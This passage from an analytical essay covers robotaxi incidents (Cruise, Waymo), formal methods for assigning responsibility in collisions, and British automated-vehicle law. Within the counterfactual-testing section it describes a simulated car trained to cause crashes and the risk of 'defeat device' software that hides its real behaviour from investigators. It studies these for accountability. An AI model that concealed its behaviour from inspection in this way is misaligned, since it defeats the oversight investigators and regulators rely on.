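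In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the recall had fixed the problem and what caused the later incidents. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after the update was complete. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) adds that the total is not public.

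The update may still have made a difference. The defective software was in wide use for about two months, compared with almost a year for the updated software, so most incidents could have come after the update even if they had become rarer. Waymo told Reuters that it had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). That is encouraging, although the period includes the summer holidays and a violation leads to a citation only if somebody records it.

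### Four kinds of specification failure

The two cases involve at least three kinds of failure, and possibly a fourth.

| Kind of failure | Example | What could have caught it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing rule | The Cruise car did not have to wait for clearance after a collision | Someone who thought of the situation in advance |
| Wrong belief | The Cruise car registered a side impact; a Waymo agent reported that a bus had no active signals | Better sensing, or a rule that relies on a more dependable predicate |
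| Wrong exception | Waymo's cars moved off to avoid impeding a priority vehicle | A search for conflicts between written rules |
| Wrong implementation | Possibly the Cruise car's "immediate stop" | A comparison of the program with its specification |

The last example comes from Exponent's report, which says that the slipping wheel triggered an "immediate stop" but elsewhere describes the same mode as slowing gradually to a stop. The car took three seconds to stop. Even from its top dragging speed of 12 km/h, its average deceleration was only 1.1 m/s², whereas hard braking would have stopped it in under half a second. If "immediate" was the specification, the program did not meet it. But "immediate" may just be loose wording, since Exponent says it found no hardware or software failure.

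Because of that finding, Koopman looks beyond defects to "functional insufficiencies", where every part works as designed but the design cannot cope with the situation. Most of the failures in the table are of this type. A proof that the program matches its specification would not have revealed them, because the specification was incomplete or its predicates had the wrong values.

The categories also overlap. CarSifu's account implies that the software would have kept the car still if it had recognised a frontal impact, which would make the Cruise crash a case of wrong belief. Koopman treats it as a missing rule, on the view that no car should move after a collision based on its own diagnosis. Koopman's view seems better, because engineers can write a new rule much sooner than they can build sensors that reliably detect what is under a car.

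### What the companies did afterwards

Cruise's remote staff, who were contractors, seem to have known of the dragging almost at once. Koopman found no sign that they or Cruise called the emergency services, and a bystander called them instead. Cruise first classed the crash as minor and raised it to the most serious level only two hours later. It kept the rest of its fleet on the road.

In a report that Cruise (2024) filed with the California Public Utilities Commission, Quinn Emanuel found that more than 100 employees knew of the dragging before the company met regulators on 3 October. Those who led the meetings intended to play the full video and let it "speak for itself". In three of the meetings, poor internet connections probably kept officials from seeing it clearly, and nobody from Cruise pointed out the dragging. The company's leaders were preoccupied with correcting media reports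 that their car, not the Nissan, had caused the accident. Journalists saw a version of the video that ended just before the Cruise car hit the woman.

On 24 October, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permit for driverless cars and accused the company of failing to disclose the dragging. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that the chief executive resigned, that Cruise dismissed nine other executives and laid off 24% of its staff, and that the Justice Department was among the agencies that investigated. Koopman argues that the failure to disclose, more than the crash, eventually forced Cruise to stop operating.

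Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise meant to be open, but the law firm relied mainly on company documents and employees' memories because it did not interview the regulators. Smith (2024) notes that General Motors was also the law firm's client, and that the report contains nothing about General Motors' internal discussions.

A driving formula does not cover any of this, though engineers could write a rule about reporting in the same language as the care robot's:

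when InjuryCrash then FileReport within 1 day

Cruise would have satisfied a rule that only required it to file reports on time. It filed the required one-day report with NHTSA on 3 October, but both that report and its ten-day report left out the dragging. Cruise mentioned the dragging only in its 30-day report on 2 November, when it also recalled 950 vehicles. A better rule would require reports to include every important fact, but "important" has the same open texture as "reasonable".

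The Austin school district asked Waymo to suspend its service while school buses were picking up and dropping off students. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email from NHTSA, Topka (2025) asked whether Waymo had done so or planned to. Waymo refused the district's request, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman asks what criteria a company should use for taking cars off the road when it has proof that they break a traffic law, and points out that Waymo could have put safety drivers in them instead.

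In its defence, Waymo says that no collisions occurred and that its cars are safer around school buses than human drivers are. Human drivers do break the rule often. On 12 January, five other vehicles passed the same bus, and Waymo's chief safety officer said human drivers in the Austin district committed more than 10,000 violations a year before a recent decline. But people drive far more cars there than Waymo does, so comparing the two records would require knowing how many stopped school buses each group met.

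## Computing who was responsible for a collision

Investigators of the Cruise crash established what the pedestrian, the Nissan's driver and the driverless car each did, but those facts alone don't show how much each was responsible. Computer scientists have proposed several methods for calculating this, and applying them to one invented collision shows where the methods give different answers.

An automated car turns left across the oncoming lane of a road with a 50 km/h limit. A driver is approaching in that lane at 72 km/h (20 m/s), but a parked van hides her from the car's sensors and the car from her. When the car emerges from behind the van, she is 40 m from the point where their paths cross, and the car needs four seconds to clear her lane. She reacts within one second and brakes at 8 m/s², but she needs 45 m to stop and hits the car at about 32 km/h. At the speed limit, she would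 have stopped within 26 m. Without the van, the car's software would have detected her and waited.

Under RSS, as Hasuo explains, whoever broke any of the five rules is liable for the collision. However, the rules do not measure how much each breach contributed to it.

### Degrees of responsibility

Lawyers often start with the "but for" test, under which an act caused a collision if the collision would not have happened without it. The test fails when there were more causes than necessary. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, no single vote changed the result, so by this test nobody's vote caused the victory.

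In 2001 Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition that handles such cases. It uses a causal model, a set of variables with equations describing how each depends on the others. Roughly, an act is a cause of an outcome if the outcome would depend on that act after some change to the other variables. If five of the winner's supporters had switched sides, the result would have been 6–5, and each remaining supporter's vote would have been decisive. Each of the 11 votes is therefore a cause.

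Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, turned this into a number. The degree of responsibility of an act for an outcome is:

1 / (k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on the act. Each person who voted for the winner has a degree of responsibility of 1/6 after an 11–0 win and 1 after a 6–5 win. An act that is not a cause has a degree of 0.

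The numbers seem to fit ordinary judgement fairly well, at least in games. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey, describes an experiment by Gerstenberg and Lagnado in which groups counted triangles. Chockler and Halpern's model was better than a simple counterfactual test at predicting how people divided responsibility among the players.

For the invented collision, a simple model has two equations:

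collision = turn ∧ speeding ∧ view blocked

view blocked = van

Changing any one of the three acts prevents the collision, so k is 0 for each. The automated car's turn, the driver's speeding and the parking of the van each have a degree of responsibility of 1. These degrees add up to 3, so a court could not use them to divide the damages.

Chockler and Halpern suggest giving acts different weights when some contribute more than others. In their example, one person dumps 900 pounds of rubbish on a porch and another dumps 100, and the porch, which can bear only 999 pounds, collapses. They write that, without weights, each person's degree of responsibility is 1/2. But the porch would have held if either person had dumped nothing, so by their definition each has a degree of 1, and the weighted formula also gives 1. Weights would not distinguish between the three parties in the collision either.

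There is also work on a version that uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the people who produced it. It would give each party in the collision a share of 1/3. The shares add up to 1, but they reflect only that all three acts were necessary for the collision, so the van's driver would get the same share as the speeding driver.

### How the choice of variables changes the answer

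Suppose an overgrown hedge behind the van would have blocked the view anyway. Or suppose there was no hedge, but the speeding driver was also looking at her phone and took 2.5 seconds to react. She would then have needed 47 m to stop even at the speed limit, so either fault alone was enough for a collision. The table shows how the degrees change.

| What the model contains | Turn | Speeding | Parked van |
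|---|---|---|---|
| Turn, speeding and van only | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The hedge, as a variable | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| The hedge, as a fixed part of the scene | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The phone, as a separate variable | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |

The van driver's degree of responsibility for the same act depends on how the modeller treats the hedge. If the modeller thinks the hedge could have been absent and makes it a variable, the degree is 1/2, because the collision depends on the van after one change, removing the hedge. If the hedge is fixed, the degree is 0, because no permitted change makes the collision depend on the van. If the modeller doesn't notice the hedge, the degree is 1.

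The last row gives an odder result. A driver who only speeds has a degree of responsibility of 1 for speeding, but if she also uses her phone, her degree is 1/2 for each fault. A modeller can restore the degree of 1 by merging both faults into a single variable, "drives carefully", so opposing lawyers would presumably choose different models.

Chockler and Halpern find the same effect in a well-known puzzle. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first. In a model that records only who threw, each has a degree of responsibility of 1/2. If the model also records whose rock hit, Suzy's degree is 1 and Billy's is 0. Her degree falls back to 1/2 if the modeller excludes situations in which Billy throws and misses because his aim is assumed to be perfect.

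Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, reviews a refinement that considers what is normal or typical, because this affects which events people call causes. It could identify the speeding, rather than a van parked in a marked bay, as the cause. But somebody has to decide whether 72 km/h is abnormal on a road where most people drive at 70.

### What the car should have expected

A party may cause harm without any reason to expect it. Chockler and Halpern therefore define a separate degree of blame, which is the party's average degree of responsibility, weighted by probability, over all the situations it considered possible before acting. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, and nobody knows which rifle has the only live bullet. The marksman with the bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

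Suppose the automated car's software estimated a 2% chance that the van was hiding a car moving too fast to stop. The automated car's degree of blame is then 0.02. That is low, but a car that took a 2% risk of a crash on ten turns a day would crash every five days on average. If the designers had left hidden cars out of the software, the probability and the degree of blame would both be 0, so designers could reduce the car's blame by ignoring a danger.

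Chockler and Halpern address this by computing blame from the beliefs that the party should have had. In their example, a doctor gives a patient a fatal drug without knowing its side effects. His degree of blame is 0 relative to what he knew, but high relative to what he would have known if he had read the literature and checked the patient's blood pressure. A lawyer has to convince the court which of the two applies, and the formula takes that decision as an input.

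### Counterfactual questions for the car's program

A human driver can explain her decision in court. *'Put the Car on the Stand'* (Judson, Elacqua and colleagues, 2023) proposes a substitute for this explanation when the car is automated. Its tool, soid, lets an investigator find out what the car's program would have decided in other circumstances.

The investigator starts from the car's log at the critical moment and changes some of the recorded values, such as the other car's turn signal. The tool then uses symbolic execution, which runs the program with symbols in place of the changed values and collects every path the program could take. A solver checks the resulting formula to establish whether the car *would* have moved in all the altered situations or *might* have stayed still in at least one. If it might have stayed still, the solver returns an example of such a situation, which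 helps the investigator choose the next question.

Judson and colleagues tested this on a simulated crash. A car without right of way entered a junction because another car was signalling a right turn, but that car went straight on. They trained three versions of the first car with different rewards. The "standard" version was penalised heavily for crashing and rewarded for speed, the "impatient" one was rewarded only for speed, and the "pathological" one was rewarded mainly for causing crashes. All three moved off in the same way, so it was impossible to tell from the crash alone which version was driving.

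| Question | Standard | Impatient | Pathological | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the car move? | Yes | Yes | Yes | 4 s |
| Might it have stayed still with a different signal? | Yes | No | No | 8 s |
| The same, with an irrelevant third car nearby | Yes | No | No | 16–17 s |
| Might it have stayed still if the other car's position could vary too? | Yes | No | Yes | 139–280 s |

The second and fourth rows together distinguish all three versions. The standard car responds to the signal, and the impatient car always goes. The pathological car sometimes waits, which is consistent with letting another vehicle pull out in order to hit it. The solver supplies only the situation in which the car waits, so the investigator has to recognise that the purpose of waiting is to cause a collision.

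Varying the position is slow because it can take any value in a range, while the signal has only three possible values. Judson and colleagues report that "would" and "might" questions took nearly identical times, but this is true only when the signal is varied. When the position is varied, one kind of question about the pathological car took 166 seconds and the other took 280.

The tool examines the whole program, not just the machine-learned part. In a second test, a correct decision tree for health risks received weights in pounds and heights in inches instead of metric units. The tool found in four seconds that some other weight would have changed the result from low to high risk. A method that examined only the decision tree would have missed the error.

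In the hypothetical collision, an investigator could ask whether the automated car would have waited if it had detected a car 40 m away at 72 km/h. If so, she could ask whether any size of hidden area would have made it wait. If none would, the program treats a road it can't see as empty, which is a design decision that somebody at the company made or overlooked. She can't analyse the other two parties this way, so they have to testify as usual.

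### Intention without a mind

Judson and colleagues point out that courts can't replay a person's thoughts, so they infer purpose from whether the person's conduct was consistent with it. An investigator can judge a program in the same way, and Judson and colleagues do so without claiming that the pathological car wanted to hurt anyone. The investigator can then ask what follows for the program's controller, meaning the person or company that deployed it. Judson and colleagues leave open how the law should treat a controller who released a program that behaves as if it meant to cause crashes, even though nobody intended this.

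This use of "intention" seems sensible because it ties the word to a pattern of decisions that both sides in a trial can test. It is narrower than it sounds, though, because the tool has no model of traffic and holds the surroundings fixed while the program decides. The tool can show that the car would have waited, but not that waiting would have avoided a crash.

The investigator also needs the program itself and a trustworthy log. Judson and colleagues mention the risk of a "defeat device", like the software used to cheat in vehicle emissions tests. In 2023 their tool handled only programs without random choices and did not support deep neural networks, so it could not analyse the driving models in many automated cars.

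### Responsibility as a share of the effort

Some roboticists define responsibility as each party's share of the effort to avoid a collision. Two drivers who meet in a narrow street, for example, usually both give way a little. Leung, Bajcsy and colleagues illustrate the idea with a car joining a motorway in *Towards Data-Driven Synthesis of Autonomous Vehicle Safety Concepts* (2021). In their calculation, the car already in the lane can brake and steer only gently, while the joining car keeps full control but has a lower top speed, so the joining car has to leave a larger gap. They chose these limits by hand and argued that future ones should come from data.

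Cosner, Chen and colleagues (2023) learned the shares of responsibility from data in *Learning Responsibility Allocations for Safe Human-Robot Interaction with Applications to Autonomous Driving*. They define a safety margin as the smallest distance there would be between two cars over the next second if both kept their speed and direction, minus 0.4 m. A control barrier function limits how quickly this margin may shrink.

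Suppose the margin is shrinking 2 m/s faster than the limit allows. With an even split, each car has to make up 1 m/s by braking or steering. A number γ (gamma) for each car then shifts the burden:

required contribution = 1 + γ

If γ is 0.5 for one car and −0.5 for the other, the first has to contribute 1.5 m/s and the second 0.5 m/s. Cosner and colleagues proved that the cars stay apart if both contribute the required amount and the values of γ add up to at least zero.

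Cosner and colleagues trained a neural network to estimate γ from recordings of traffic in Boston's Seaport district. In their examples, it gave a following car more responsibility than the car ahead, and it made a car stopped at a junction responsible for not obstructing one already crossing. Both results are intuitive, but recordings don't show whether a driver slowed down because she had to or because she wanted to. Cosner and colleagues deal with this by choosing the largest values of γ that fit the recorded driving, so the shares of responsibility depend partly on that choice.

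They then tested the learned shares in 120 simulated drives.

| Assumption about other drivers | Human driving that broke the condition | Drives with a safety violation |
|---|---|---|
| They do the worst possible thing | 44.0% | 0.8% |
| They do half the work | 8.1% | 2.5% |
| They do their learned share | 9.5% | 0.8% |

The learned shares appear to combine the safety of the first assumption with the realism of the second. However, the percentages in the last column correspond to one, three and one of the 120 drives, so the improvement over an even split is a difference of two drives.

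### Assigning shares after a crash

Cosner and colleagues also analysed a crash much like the invented one. One car turned onto a road where another was driving. At first the turning car had the larger share of responsibility, but the shares became similar as it entered the lane. Both cars then contributed less than they should have, and the car already on the road fell much further short because it kept accelerating. Cosner and colleagues conclude that this second car was "ultimately culpable", though they accept this is subjective and one of many possible readings.

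Their network can't judge the invented collision from the start. The recordings lacked lane directions, so they used only pairs of cars whose headings differed by no more than 100 degrees. An oncoming car's heading differs by about 180 degrees until the turn begins. The method also assumes that each car can measure the other's position and speed, so the automated car would fall short for not responding to a driver it could not detect. The parked van would not count at all, because it wasn't moving and so made no effort.

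Remy, Chang and Leung (2026), in *Learning Probabilistic Responsibility Allocations for Multi-Agent Interactions*, measure effort by how far each driver departs from what she wanted to do. Their software squares each driver's departure, multiplies it by a weight, and looks for the smallest total that keeps everyone safe. Suppose two cars have to slow down by 4 m/s² between them, and their weights are 1 and 3. Ignoring some smaller terms, the first car slows by 3 m/s² and the second by 1 m/s². A *higher* weight therefore means less responsibility, although it is also written γ.

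An earlier model produced a single allocation of responsibility for each scene. Remy and colleagues replaced it with a probability distribution, because either driver may give way on a narrow street, and an average of the two outcomes would have both cars stop halfway. They trained the model on INTERACTION, a dataset of recorded traffic. The dataset has no labels for responsibility, so they judged the allocations by how well they reproduced the drivers' actual movements.

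The result depends on what the software assumes a driver wants. Remy and colleagues mention one simple assumption, that the driver wants to keep a constant speed. A driver who slows from 72 km/h to the 50 km/h limit then counts as making an effort for others, even though the law already requires her to slow down.

### Can typical driving set the standard?

Recordings of human driving can answer some questions of responsibility, such as who should go first when two cars meet at a narrow bridge. Physics doesn't determine the answer, and any custom works if everyone knows it. Recordings show what the custom is, and an automated car that ignored it would surprise people. Cosner and colleagues suggest comparing responsibility shares between regions, which makes sense for customs of this kind.

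Speed and following distance are different, because driving too fast or too close is dangerous even when everyone accepts it. A model trained on the German motorway recordings, where tailgating was common, would rate drivers who kept a proper distance as unusually generous.

Leung and colleagues doubt that recorded movements are enough. They also want people to label scenes, judging whether a manoeuvre was acceptable and what the driver should have done instead. Such labels would at least measure opinions about how people ought to drive. The labellers could still be wrong about the law, or too forgiving of faults they share with the drivers.

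### Who had the power to prevent it

Logics for strategic agents instead test whether a party had a strategy that would have prevented the outcome whatever the others did. In the causal model, the other parties' actions stay as they were unless the modeller changes them.

Under this test, only the automated car was responsible. It could have ruled out a collision in the oncoming lane by waiting, however fast anyone was driving. The speeding driver could not have ruled one out even at 50 km/h, because the car might have pulled out when she was only 20 m away. The van's driver could have parked elsewhere, but he could not have stopped the other two from colliding.

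The strategy must also rely only on what the party knows. A car that can't see past the van can't follow the strategy "turn when nobody is coming", but it could have waited until the road was in view.

The answer also depends on which moment is considered. Once the automated car was in view, the driver could no longer avoid it by braking, but she could have slowed down a few seconds earlier. And someone who could prevent harm isn't always obliged to. A driver on a main road could avoid many collisions by stopping at every side street, but nobody expects her to.

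### What a court would still have to decide

A court might accept all these calculations and still not know who was negligent. For example, it would have to consider whether the harm was foreseeable. The van driver's calculated degree of responsibility is the same whether or not he parked legally. But if he parked in a marked bay, he probably did nothing wrong, whereas if he ignored a ban on parking near the junction, he broke a rule meant to prevent collisions like this one.

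The standard of care is just as important. Speeding is easy to judge because the limit is a number, but a judge would have to decide how long a careful driver waits behind a van before turning. None of the methods supplies this standard. Chockler and Halpern's method requires someone to specify what the car should have believed, and Judson and colleagues leave the investigator to decide whether a program is "reasonable" or "reckless".

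The simple causal model also leaves out the people behind the automated car. A modeller could add the engineer who decided how the software treats hidden areas, the manager who shortened the tests, and the operator who kept sending cars through the junction after a near miss. Each has a degree of 1 if a different decision would have prevented the collision, but so does the town planner who approved the junction. To decide which of them was careless, a court would have to look at what they knew and what others in their position would have done. Judson and colleagues compare the controller to an employer, who has to train staff properly before sending them out to work.

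Compensation need not match the shares of responsibility either. Chockler and Halpern note that in standard American tort law, a wrongdoer's responsibility does not shrink merely because someone else also caused the injury. Under joint and several liability, if the court found the company behind the automated car liable and the speeding driver had no money, an injured passenger could recover the full amount from the company.

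## British law and the careful and competent driver

The methods for computing responsibility leave the standard of care to the courts. British courts compare a human driver with a careful and competent one, and Parliament has extended this comparison to automated vehicles. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the Secretary of State for Transport may authorise cars to drive themselves in Great Britain. The Act also determines which companies and people are responsible for such a car, regardless of any proofs about its software.

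### The self-driving test

To pass the self-driving test, a car must be able to travel "autonomously", "safely" and "legally" in particular places and circumstances. It travels autonomously if its equipment controls it and nobody is watching the car or the road in order to intervene immediately. "Safely" means to an acceptably safe standard, and "legally" means with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction.

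A proof that a car never breaks traffic rules would therefore show more than the test requires. To prove that it breaks them rarely enough, an engineer would need a maximum acceptable probability, but the Act's definitions do not include one.

Under the Act, a car commits a traffic infraction if it does something that would be an offence, or would lead to a penalty charge, had a person been in control. The assessor must assume that nothing can be proved about this hypothetical person's state of mind. A speeding car therefore commits an infraction even if its software had recorded a higher limit. Verification of rational agents, by contrast, depends on the program's beliefs, since it shows only that the program never chooses an option it believes is unsafe.

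A formula applied to a car's recorded movements could identify every breach of exact rules such as speed limits. But careless driving, which means driving below the standard of a competent and careful driver, is also an offence in Britain. Testing whether a car drives legally therefore involves the same vague standard as testing whether it drives safely.

The Act is stricter once a car is on the road. The Secretary of State can suspend the authorisation or fine the company for a single infraction, even if the car's overall risk remains acceptably low.

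### Ten principles instead of a number

The Secretary of State must prepare a statement of safety principles and may not authorise any car until both Houses of Parliament have approved the statement. The principles must be designed to make automated cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and to make British roads safer than they would be without automated cars.

The government published a draft in June 2026 in the Department for Transport's consultation paper *Automated vehicles* (2026). The draft sets the standard at "equivalent", the lowest level the Act allows, and describes good driving in ten principles. Officials considered and rejected a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. British trials are too small to show whether a car meets such a target, and Mobileye had already calculated how many miles of driving that kind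 of proof would require. Collision rates also differ between types of road, and some police forces' records are unreliable.

The Department for Transport cites Waymo's finding of 85% fewer serious-injury crashes over 56.7 million miles in the United States. That comparison is with average drivers, including drunk and distracted ones, so it does not show that the cars match careful and competent drivers.

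In workshops the department commissioned, members of the public described careful driving as a set of behaviours, not as a collision rate. Driving examiners judge learners the same way, and the British driving-test agency has adapted its examiners' framework for automated vehicles. The Dutch vehicle authority, which is considering a similar approach for lane-keeping systems, defines a careful and competent driver as one good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

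### What respondents said about measurement

A companion document with the same short title, the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), summarises 80 responses to an earlier call for evidence. Organisations sent 65 of them, but none came from universities or disability groups.

Some respondents thought nobody could measure the standard, because case law contains no absolute standard for careless or dangerous driving and so none for careful driving. One respondent questioned whether anyone could identify careful and competent drivers to compare the machines with. Others proposed that automated cars should react faster than the 1.6 seconds that, according to these respondents, courts consider reasonable for a person, or should be ten times safer than human drivers.

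Most respondents who suggested measures for the annual safety report chose collisions and casualties, often counted per mile. The Department for Transport also reports wide support for counting near misses and harsh braking, which would give earlier warning of danger. Several companies objected that near misses are not a useful or practical measure, and another respondent noted that human drivers' near misses usually go unrecorded.

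A runtime monitor could easily count near misses once someone had decided how close a near miss is. Harsh braking is easier to define but harder to interpret, because a car that brakes hard for a child would score worse than one that fails to detect her and narrowly misses her.

### Which principles a formula could state

The table gives examples of what engineers could formalise under each draft principle, and what would remain a matter of judgement.

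| Draft principle | What a formula could state | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Obey traffic law and the Highway Code | Speed limits, red lights | What counts as careless |
| 2. Keep control of the vehicle | Limits on skidding | How smooth is smooth enough |
| 3. Predict and respond to hazards | A maximum response time | What counts as a hazard |
| 4. Adapt to road and weather | Longer gaps when grip is low | How large a "safe margin" is |
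| 5. Behave predictably | Signalling a set time before a turn | What other people understand |
| 6. Improve road safety for all | A maximum casualty rate for each group | Which increases are "disproportionate" |
| 7. Interact safely with all road users | A minimum distance when passing cyclists | What is "considerate" |
| 8. Interact safely with emergency services | Making way for a siren | Unusual instructions from an officer |
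| 9. Stay within design limits | Driving itself only in permitted places | Whether a limit is near |
| 10. Suit the territory | Which recordings to exclude | Whether the rest are representative |

The ninth principle is the easiest to formalise, because each authorisation must specify where and in what circumstances the car may drive itself:

G (self-driving → permitted place ∧ permitted conditions)

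Metric temporal logic also suits the rules on handing control back to a person. The Act calls the car's request a transition demand. If the person has not taken over by the end of the transition period, the car must deal with this safely. If that means stopping, the rule becomes:

G (demand ∧ G[0,T] ¬person in control → F[T,T+d] stopped safely)

Here T is the transition period and d is the time allowed for stopping. The Act requires T to be long enough for the person to prepare and take control, but does not specify it in seconds. "Stopped safely" would also need a definition, since stopping in a motorway lane may be more dangerous than driving on.

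Clinch and Chamberlayne, in *Stewarts Responds To Department For Transport And Centre For Connected And Autonomous*, criticise the wording of two principles. They would replace the duty to "seek to minimise" risk with a duty to take active steps, and they find "be considerate around" too weak a duty towards people such as pedestrians and cyclists. Stronger wording would not make either duty measurable. A planner can search for the movement with the least expected harm only after someone has decided how to weigh a passenger's injury against a cyclist's.

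Under the tenth principle, human driving data should come from a representative sample of British drivers who are sober and attentive and who obey the traffic rules. This is a sensible way to keep companies from basing their safe distances on ordinary tailgating. But engineers need a definition of obeying the rules before they can select such drivers from a recording. If they used the Munich formulas as that definition, they would exclude 63% of the vehicles recorded on German motorways.

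### Open texture, exceptions and conflicting duties

In *On the problem of making autonomous vehicles conform to traffic law* (2017), the legal-informatics researcher Henry Prakken examined Dutch traffic law and found several features that make it hard to turn into a program. One is the open texture of general duties, such as the duty not to endanger or obstruct other road users, which applies even where no specific rule does. The British offence of careless driving has a similar role. An engineer can list examples of the conduct these laws forbid, but cannot list every case.

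Exceptions cause a related problem, because courts can accept some that nobody has written down. The researchers who formalised German rules added each exception to the formula with "not" in front of it, which works only for written exceptions. A driver might cross a solid line to avoid a collapsing wall, and a formula without that exception would count this as a violation. Logics of defeasible reasoning, on which Prakken also works, allow a program to withdraw a conclusion when an exception turns up, but the program still has to recognise which reasons justify an exception.

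Duties can also conflict, as when an ambulance comes up behind a car at a red light. German law lets the car cross the stop line to make way. The Highway Code expects drivers to make way while still obeying traffic signs. A car designed for German roads would therefore need more than a switch to driving on the left to comply with British rules. The draft British principles include both obeying traffic law and interacting safely with emergency services, but do not rank them.

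### The case for a published threshold

The Munich group answers such objections by arguing that courts need vague rules less when a car records its own driving.

A precise, published threshold is also fair. Two companies whose cars leave the same gap get the same verdict, whichever judge or official hears the case. Developers know the rule before they build the car, and an injured person's lawyer can check whether the car complied.

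The main weakness of a numerical threshold is that developers may do only enough to meet it. A two-second gap may be enough on a dry road but careless in fog, and a company could cite the published number in both cases. A regulator can add numbers for fog and ice, but will never have one for every situation.

The technology trade association techUK, in *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*, supports principles based on behaviour instead of numerical targets. It asks for more guidance on how officials will apply these principles, but also wants officials to judge behaviour flexibly and in context. This flexibility protects a developer whose car briefly breaks a rule for a good reason.

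The best compromise seems to be a minimum threshold. A car that falls below it has driven badly unless the company can justify what the car did, but a car that meets it may still have driven carelessly. Speed limits already work this way. A driver doing 65 mph in thick fog is under the motorway limit but can still be convicted of careless driving.

### A competent driver in numbers

United Nations Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, includes a numerical model of a competent and careful driver. The model driver sees a risk once a vehicle cutting in has moved more than 0.375 m from the centre of its lane. The driver takes 0.4 s to assess the risk and another 0.75 s to begin braking. The braking then builds up over 0.6 s to 0.774 g, or about 7.6 m/s². The model separates collisions that the automated car should prevent from those it cannot be expected to.

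A test laboratory can apply these numbers without defining "competent", but other sources give different numbers. The table compares the delay before braking and the distance a car covers in that time at 30 mph. The first figure follows from the Highway Code's "thinking distance".

| Source | Delay before braking | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| Highway Code | 0.67 s | 9 m |
| Regulation 157 | 1.15 s | 15 m |
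| Court practice, according to respondents | 1.6 s | 21 m |

The Highway Code's driver stops within 23 m, and so has already slowed to about 10 mph at the point where the slowest of these drivers begins to brake. The figures serve different purposes, and a regulator who wanted a single threshold would have to choose between them.

The model also reduces competence to reacting and braking. A careful driver who sees a queue in the next lane expects someone to pull out and slows down beforehand, but the model driver reacts only once a vehicle moves.

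A draft UN regulation on automated driving systems is much broader. It requires, "as a general concept", that these systems be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Authorities would examine the company's safety management, its test methods and a safety case, which sets out claims about safety with arguments and evidence for each. In June 2026 the Department for Transport expected the regulation to come into force in early 2027, if adopted.

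### The computer driver in a negligence case

In *Winning the Imitation Game* (2023), William Widen and Philip Koopman propose that the law should treat the "computer driver" as owing other people the same duty of care as a human driver. The manufacturer would be liable if the computer drove in a way that would be negligent for a human.

An injured person would then not need to find the fault in the software, which can require costly experts. In the Waymo cases, for instance, a jury could decide that a careful driver stops for a school bus, and it would not need to hear about the software release that caused the violations. Judges and juries also have long experience of judging human driving, including in situations that no rule covers.

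But a human standard may excuse a machine for not using its advantages over human drivers. In Exponent's view, the Cruise car could have braked in time to miss the pedestrian, but a human driver could not have. If so, hitting her was not negligent by human standards, though driving on with her under the car surely was.

### Who answers for an authorised car

Under the British scheme, every authorised car must have an authorised self-driving entity, normally a company, with general responsibility for ensuring that the car continues to pass the self-driving test. The entity must be of good repute and good financial standing. If the car can travel without anyone ready to take over, a licensed operator may also be responsible for detecting and responding to problems during the journey.

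The user-in-charge is a person who sits in a position to take control while the car drives itself. With some exceptions, this person commits no offence through the way the car drives. This immunity does not cover the person's condition or qualifications, so it would not excuse someone who was drunk. After taking back control, the person must again drive as a careful and competent driver would.

If the hypothetical collision beside the parked van happened in Britain and involved an authorised car turning right, its user-in-charge would not be guilty of careless driving. The car would have committed a traffic infraction if a careful driver would have waited until they could see the road. The Secretary of State could then order the company to correct the fault, compensate the victims or pay a penalty. The Act contains no exception for software that met its specification.

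Compensation normally comes from the insurer. Anthony Gold's *Who Is Liable When A Robotaxi Crashes In Britain?* (2026) explains that, under a 2018 law, an injured person does not have to prove negligence to claim from the insurer of a car that was driving itself. The speeding driver could claim too, but a court could reduce her compensation for contributing to the accident.

For a long time, California had no way to ticket a driverless car. Since July 2026, its police have been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer when a car breaks a traffic law. The notice depends on what the car did, so a manufacturer can still receive one even if it has a proof about the planning software.

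The European Union has revised its product liability law for products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The new directive expressly treats software as a product, and an injured person does not have to show that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect. A car that meets its specification can still fail this test if the specification was inadequate.

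### Withheld information

In Britain, an omission like Cruise's silence about the dragging could be a crime. Under the Act, a company commits an offence if it gives the Secretary of State information that is false or misleading in a way that matters to safety, or fails to provide safety-relevant information when required. It has a defence if it took all reasonable precautions. The maximum penalty for an individual is five years in prison.

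Information matters to safety if it would affect "a reasonable observer's assessment" of how safely the car is likely to travel. This is another open-textured test, but it would be hard to replace with a formula. For example, a list of reportable facts drawn up before October 2023 might well have omitted a car dragging someone after it had stopped.

The maximum sentence rises to 14 years if honest information would have revealed a heightened risk of a particular kind of incident, and someone then dies or suffers serious injury in an incident of that kind. Prosecutors do not also have to prove that the person would have escaped injury if the company had been honest. The company can defend itself by proving that its offence no longer had a significant effect on that risk.

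Regulations may require the company to nominate someone responsible for its information. If the company commits an offence by breaching these duties, that person is also guilty unless they took all reasonable precautions. A senior manager who consents to the offence or connives in it is guilty too.

### The position in November 2026

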